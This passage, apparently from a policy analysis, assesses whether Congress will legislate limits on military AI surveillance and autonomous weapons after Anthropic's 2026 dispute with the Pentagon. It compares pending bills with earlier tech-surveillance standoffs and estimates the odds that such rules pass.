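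The main proposal to stop this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would ban agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court's approval to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but it never became law. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could go on buying the same data. That is a real weakness, but the US government can arrest people in the United States and put them on a no-fly list, which those other buyers can't do.

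AI makes the loophole more important, as Amodei argued. Congress could ban the government from buying the data, as the 2024 bill would have done, or ban certain kinds of AI analysis of it, as the Senate's surveillance clause tries to do. A purchase ban is easier to check, because a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice. A ban on analysis also covers data the government already has, but it is very hard to prove that somebody ran a forbidden query on a classified network.

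A warrant rule for Section 702 would not address data purchases or AI analysis, though it would protect some of the people those practices affect. It would protect only Americans. The same is true of Anthropic's surveillance limit, since the company accepted foreign intelligence work.

### How the texts compare with Anthropic's limits

| Text | No mass surveillance of Americans | No weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved |
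|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in the defence acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 (law) | Absent | Absent; Congress hears about changes, approvals and waivers |
| Coons-Reed bill, the basis of the Senate committee's text (not law by 9 December) | Weakened; a warrant rule with an exception for lawful activities | Weakened; allowed with "appropriate" human judgment, testing and review |
| House subcommittee's section on AI policy (not law by 9 December) | Absent | Absent; the Pentagon updates its own guidelines |
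| Warrant rule for Section 702 (proposed) | Partly met; covers searches of one database | Absent |

None of the texts fully meets either limit. The Coons-Reed bill's weapons provisions probably come closest, even though they would allow what Anthropic refused. Anthropic objected that today's models are too unreliable for the job, and the bill would require the Pentagon to test reliability in realistic conditions. If current language models are as unreliable as Anthropic thinks, this testing would keep them out of weapons, but only if the testing director is honest and has enough staff.

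Anthropic's limit on surveillance was meant to go further than current law, so an exception for whatever that law permits almost completely defeats the limit's purpose.

### Did the dispute cause any of this?

Most of the Senate's weapons text is older than the dispute. The phrase about human judgment dates from 2012, the reviews largely follow the 2023 directive, and in 2023 members of both parties sought the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. Congress had also been slowly adding oversight, with a new reporting duty in each of the previous three defence acts. A fourth, slightly stronger one in the 2027 act would have been unsurprising even without the Anthropic dispute. The surveillance clause is harder to explain as part of this trend, because those reporting duties concerned only weapons.

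Lawmakers connected their bills to the dispute. Slotkin and Schiff both responded to it within weeks, and Bloomberg Law described the Senate committee's draft as a result of it. The draft was the committee's first attempt at this kind of regulation.

But the war with Iran was another cause. It began on 28 February, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, and that officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) connects Kelly's amendment to the growing use of AI in Iran and Ukraine. The committee's full defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also has sections on oversight of the rules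 of engagement and on the Pentagon's efforts to reduce civilian harm, neither obviously connected to Anthropic. By September a hearing in Washington was examining whether AI targeting moves too fast for people to check it, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

A war with civilian deaths is a much stronger focusing event than a contract dispute, so it probably contributed at least as much to the weapons rules. The war does not explain the surveillance clause, because a bombing in Iran gives Americans no reason to worry about their own location data.

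Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were also bad for other reasons. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration. Two sections of the Senate's bill limit travel money for the office of Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The same bill also limits travel money for the defence secretary's office and the Air Force secretary, and committees often use such limits to get information from officials, so the sections on Michael's office are weak evidence of revenge for his treatment of Anthropic.

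The Senate draft does not settle the issues Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. It would let a commander use an autonomous weapon after making a judgment that the Pentagon considers appropriate, and it would arguably let the NSA analyse purchased data. If the draft became law unchanged, a supplier with Anthropic's views would still have to refuse the same contract.

The dispute therefore probably sped up the weapons rules somewhat but added little to their content. It probably also led the committee to include domestic surveillance in its draft. There is little reason to think it affected Section 702. The argument over warrants had already led to a tied House vote two years earlier, and accounts of the June lapse attribute it to privacy concerns and the quarrel over the intelligence office.

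## How the AI dispute compares with the earlier ones

Anthropic's refusal probably helped put a surveillance clause into the Senate committee's defence bill, but many such clauses never become law. The earlier disputes give some idea of its chances. The table lists 17 of them, with Anthropic's at the end. "Vehicle" means the kind of bill that carried the statute.

| Dispute | Statute? | On whose terms? | Lasted five years? | Vehicle | Did the public dispute cause it? |
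|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI wiretap bill (US, 1992–94) | Yes, CALEA | Compromise | Yes | Its own bill | No; it narrowed the law |
| Clipper chip (US, 1993–96) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Encryption exports (US, 1996–2000) | No; new regulations | – | – | – | – |
| Internet companies after Snowden (US, 2013–15) | Yes, USA FREEDOM Act | Compromise | Yes | Its own bill, with a sunset as deadline | In small part |
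| Lavabit (US, 2013) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft's Irish emails (US, 2013–18) | Yes, CLOUD Act | Compromise that favoured the government | Yes | Spending bill | Yes, for the half on American warrants |
| Apple's locked iPhone (US, 2016) | No | – | – | – | – |
| British surveillance bill (2015–16) | Yes | Government's | Yes | Government bill | No |
| WhatsApp and Signal on message scanning (Britain, 2023) | Yes | Government's, with an assurance | Too early to say | Government bill | No |
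| British notice amendments (2023–24) | Yes | Government's | Too early to say | Government bill | No |
| Apple's encrypted backups (Britain, 2025–26) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Australian access bill (2018) | Yes | Government's | Yes | Government bill | No |
| French messaging clause (2025) | No; parliament removed it | – | – | – | – |
| Google and Project Maven (US, 2018) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Facial recognition in Washington State (2018–20) | Yes | Mostly Microsoft's | Yes | Its own bill | Yes, in large part |
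| Facial recognition pauses (US, 2020) | None from Congress | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft and Israeli intelligence (2025) | No | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon (US, 2025–26) | Not by 9 December 2026 | – | – | Defence bill, pending | – |

A statute followed 8 of the 17 earlier disputes. All six laws that are old enough to judge have lasted, but the public dispute was a main cause of only two. The government's own text became law four times, always in Britain or Australia. A company got most of what it wanted once, in a state legislature.

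Anthropic wanted limits on what the government may do, and standoffs have a worse record of producing such limits. Of the eight statutes, only the USA FREEDOM Act and Washington State's law were mainly meant to restrict an agency. The other six gave the state new access to data or protected access it already had. The table leaves out three refusals that were secret at the time, by Qwest, Yahoo and an unnamed provider. After two of them, Congress gave the government the legal wording it wanted.

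Eight in 17 is 47%, but that share is very uncertain. Even if the 17 disputes were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 69%. They weren't chosen at random, and famous disputes are probably more likely to have led to a law. The cases also aren't independent, since Apple took part in at least six of them.

The share also depends on how you count. If the three British laws are treated as one long dispute, it is 6 in 15, or 40%. If Maven, the 2020 pauses and Microsoft's Israeli contract are left out because the companies mostly stopped selling instead of contesting a demand, it is 8 in 14, or 57%. Congress passed a statute after three of nine disputes, which is the most relevant figure for forecasting what it will do. The president supported the bill all three times.

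### Estimating the odds of a binding rule

Just after the Senate committee finished its draft in June 2026, a forecaster could have estimated the chance of a binding rule on military AI that year from two starting points, which would have led to very different estimates.

**Introduced bills.** Members of the last full Congress introduced 16,554 measures, and 274 became law.

274 ÷ 16,554 = 1.7%

Senate Democrats had introduced five bills on military AI by mid-June. The bills overlapped and faced the same opponents, so they would mostly pass or fail together. If each had a 1.7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass was between about 2%, if they all passed or failed together, and about 8%, if their chances were independent (1 − (1 − 0.017)⁵).

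GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) compared the previous year's drafts of the defence bill with the final law. It lists 20 AI provisions that matter to contractors, 14 from the drafts and 6 new, and names two draft provisions that negotiators dropped.

14 ÷ (14 + 2) = 88%

Most of the gap exists because a committee-approved provision has already passed obstacles that stop most bills. Committees sent fewer than one in ten of the bills to the floor. If nearly all the laws came from those bills, a bill that got out of committee had roughly a one-in-six chance of becoming law, ten times the average bill's chance. Joining a bill that Congress passes nearly every year improved the odds about another fivefold.

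The 88% survival rate is still too high for the rules on autonomous weapons. GovWin's list contains mostly pilot programmes, task forces and frameworks, which few people oppose. Its outright bans target Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and nothing on it limits what the Pentagon may do with AI in weapons or surveillance. GovWin may also have left out some dropped provisions, which would make the survival rate look higher than it was.

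Both of the dropped provisions it names had appeared in only one chamber's draft. The detailed weapons rules and the surveillance clause were also in only one draft, the Senate's. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the whole bill, but the Senate's version had not moved beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

Controversial provisions also fail more often. Basumallik and colleagues note that negotiators dropped a plan to override state AI laws shortly before the 2026 act passed. The act also omitted renewals of two cybersecurity programmes that were about to expire, MeriTalk reported. In December 2026 negotiators were expected to remove a House plan for closer technical integration with the Israeli military, even though Republicans had pushed for it and still controlled Congress (Responsible Statecraft's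 *Bombshell* (2026)).

It seems reasonable to halve the survival rate for the weapons rules, because the House draft addressed the subject, and to cut it to a quarter for the surveillance clause, which had no counterpart in that draft. The defence act might also fail. The 2026 act passed by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, according to Holland & Knight (2025), but the House passed the 2027 version by only four votes, so its chance of becoming law seems to be about 90%.

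- Weapons rules: 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.9 = about 40%
- Surveillance clause: 0.88 × 0.25 × 0.9 = about 20%

The halving and quartering are guesses. Someone who expected the House to accept the Senate's text could defend a figure near 80% for both. These estimates are also for the committee's wording, which doesn't meet either of Anthropic's limits. The 2% to 8% from introduced bills is a better guide for a statute that fully meets them.

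Even a rule that passed might not last. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could add a sunset of one or two years so that it has to correct mistakes. That is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but the rule would fail the five-year test unless Congress kept renewing it. The lapse of Section 702 shows that renewal isn't automatic, even for a power the intelligence agencies badly want.

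### Conditions that went with earlier statutes

The three statutes that Congress passed after a public standoff had several things in common, and the AI dispute shares only some of them.

| Condition | CALEA (1994) | USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | CLOUD Act (2018) | AI dispute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must-pass bill or deadline | No | Deadline | Spending bill | Defence bill |
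| Legal uncertainty that hurt both sides | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly hurts suppliers |
| Industry unity | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong | On the punishment, but not on the limits |
| Support in both parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| President's support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the general principle |

The AI dispute compares best with the earlier ones in having a draft bill and a larger bill to attach it to. Chris Coons and Jack Reed had a bill ready, much of it written in the Pentagon's own terms, and it could be attached to the defence act. Coons already had experience from working on the proposals that became part of the CLOUD Act.

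The legal situation is less favorable to legislation than it was in 2018, when court rulings had left both the Justice Department and Microsoft wanting a new law. In 2026 two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon may punish a supplier for refusing. This is a serious problem for suppliers, but the Pentagon can tolerate it because it has contracts with several other companies that allow all lawful uses, and the ruling in Washington upheld its broader designation.

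The Pentagon's position is a lot like Apple's in 2016, when existing law already suited the company. Congress could offer the department clearer rules for buying AI in return for limits on using it, but so far the department has done well without that bargain.

The Pentagon had some reason to worry about losing Claude. Before the February deadline, Axios reported that officials were concerned about the consequences, and that the Pentagon was asking big defence contractors how much they relied on the model. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power, which shrank as the Pentagon signed up the company's competitors.

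#### Rival companies

Companies were fairly united in the disputes that led to the USA FREEDOM Act and the CLOUD Act. In 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted versions of the wording that Anthropic had refused, some with extra protections, so the Pentagon could tell Congress that the industry had little difficulty with it.

The industry did unite against the designation. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google, Nvidia and Amazon, wrote that the two sides should settle contract disputes by negotiating and that emergency powers are for real emergencies. CCIA, another trade body, asked the Pentagon to "refine" its approach. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* quotes both letters. Both groups objected to how the Pentagon treats suppliers, so they would be most likely to support a law like Representative Liccardo's amendment against retaliation.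 Such a law could help the next company that refuses, but it would not change the military's own powers.

#### Republicans and the White House

All the senators who introduced military AI bills that spring were Democrats. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, said that Congress should weigh in, but most of his colleagues avoided the subject. Representative Rob Wittman and Senator Mike Rounds, who both sit on armed services committees, told NOTUS that American AI was important but declined to judge the designation. Rounds said he was waiting for a full briefing. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Anthropic and every other American company in the government's "toolbox".

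The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee still accepted the Coons-Reed language. One reason may be that the same bill does a good deal to encourage autonomous weapons. According to the committee's summary, it lets the Pentagon set up a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Republican who wants more of these weapons can support testing rules as a way to get ones that work, but has much less to gain from the surveillance clause.

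The administration wants to move quickly on AI. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its operators intend. In June President Trump gave him 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. Those orders give the White House a reason to say that no statute is needed, much as the White House's 1999 encryption rules reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate.

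### Voters, money and the midterms

Public opinion could make up for some of these weaknesses if voters cared enough, but polls are a poor way to tell whether they do. In 2016, polls on Apple's dispute with the FBI gave opposite results depending on how interviewers described the case. Questions about AI weapons have the same problem. Someone who wants software to shoot down incoming missiles may also be horrified by a machine choosing which people to kill, and "autonomous weapons" covers both. AI surveillance is even harder to ask about, because the answer probably depends on whether respondents imagine a terrorist or a neighbour being watched.

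The November 2026 elections are better evidence of general unhappiness with AI than of concern about targeting software. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. But data centres are a local issue about things like land and electricity bills, so a member of Congress who won by opposing one has no particular reason to care about targeting software.

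The industry's money didn't help it much. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent $250 million on behalf of the cryptocurrency and AI industries. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts $74.7 million spent on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how AI companies did on their own.

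Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a group that favors regulation, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against rules. That is a bit overstated, since Republicans had a terrible year with or without AI money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs were already changing tactics before election day because of a backlash in both parties. The losses are consistent with the lobbying research, in which money barely predicted who won.

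The change in who runs Congress matters more. Democrats gained nine Senate seats from Republicans and will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). From January 2027, Reed will chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, Adam Smith its House counterpart, and Coons the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The two legislators who wrote the most developed bill on autonomous weapons will both be among these chairs. Reed's committee writes the Senate's first draft of the defence act, so he will be able to shape the act for 2028 from the start.

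Smith's interest is less certain. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026) lists the war with Iran, military strikes in Latin America, the use of troops in American cities and the cost of defence, but not AI. Smith did promise in it to examine "sweetheart deals and favoritism" in contracts and to bring back a subcommittee for investigations, which could easily lead to hearings on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic and its rivals.

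President Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House if everyone voted, so 259 Democrats would need 31 Republicans. In the Senate, nine gains would bring the Democrats to 56 seats if they lost none of their own, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Their best chance is to put limits into a defence act that the president wants for other reasons. But Smith also wants a defence budget below $1 trillion, and Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, so the act may be harder to pass.

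### The school in Minab

A focusing event could persuade some of those Republicans. An obvious candidate is the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war with Iran. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by late November. Outlook India reports that Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military choose targets, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

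Unlike a contract dispute, Minab involved victims and harm that has already happened, and reformers had a bill ready. Thomas Birkland's work on disasters found that having a bill ready is important. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a law within about 17 months. On that schedule, Congress would act on Minab by the end of July 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the victims were foreign, and Americans don't worry that a drone will strike their own children's school. Second, the Senate draft addresses a different problem. Its weapons rules mostly concern machines that select and attack targets themselves, whereas in Minab people apparently acted on bad information from a system that advised them. The strike would have satisfied a rule requiring human judgment on paper. A duty to check how old the intelligence is, or a limit on how many targets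 one officer may approve in an hour, would be more useful. The House's section on AI that recommends attacks is more relevant, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide what the rules are. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft also proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents, which might at least show how common such mistakes are.

The Next Web reported in June that Maven was running Claude at the time of the Minab strike, and that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Anthropic's two limits would not have prevented the attack, because the company accepted targeting work as long as a human took part. Lawmakers who respond to the strike may therefore want stricter rules than Anthropic asked for, including rules that apply to Anthropic itself.

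### Congress, contracts or courts

People who follow the dispute disagree about which institution will end up setting the rules.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress should set these rules, rather than leaving a defence secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them. If Anthropic held firm, the government would buy from another company, and "only legislation creates constraints that survive a change of AI supplier" or of president. Rozenshtein also asks readers to imagine a normal administration in 2029 whose supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. People who support Anthropic now would presumably want that president to be able to change suppliers.

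He is persuasive about what Congress should do, and Congress clearly has the power to do it, since it already regulates military purchasing in great detail. But the Pentagon would largely decide what the central phrase in the Senate draft means, so a law with that wording would stay in force after a change of supplier or president but would not constrain either very much.

A second forecast is that contracts and purchasing will decide the outcome, as Senator Roger Wicker implied when he said there were "other sources." That forecast has been right so far. Within about two months of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had agreements with several competitors, and each supplier's limits depended on what it had negotiated.

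But Congress can also restrict what the government buys. The defence act for 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies, and the act for 2026 did the same for DeepSeek's AI. Congress could put a condition on AI purchases in the same way, and a contract that broke it would be unlawful whatever the supplier had agreed to. It restricted the Chinese companies because both parties distrust them. Contracts will probably set the limits until a similar majority wants to restrict the Pentagon's own conduct, which could take a long time.

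Anthropic has relied on judges, and some lawyers expect them to make the final decision. Morse thinks the full appeals court in Washington would probably rehear the case, which supports that view. A final victory for Anthropic would protect companies that refuse, but it would not settle the questions about surveillance or autonomous weapons. A case on those questions would need a plaintiff who could prove that the Pentagon's use of AI had harmed them. Snowden's leak made that kind of proof possible for the phone-records programme.

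Court rulings may matter more for the legislation they prompt than for what they decide. Congress changed the law after the wiretap ruling of 1970, the phone-records ruling of 2015, Microsoft's victory in 2016 and the secret provider's victory in 2022. The change after the 2015 ruling mainly restricted the government, while the other three restored powers that a court had taken away. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon's natural next step is to ask Congress for a wider supply-chain law, and Reed and Smith will chair the committees that receive the request.
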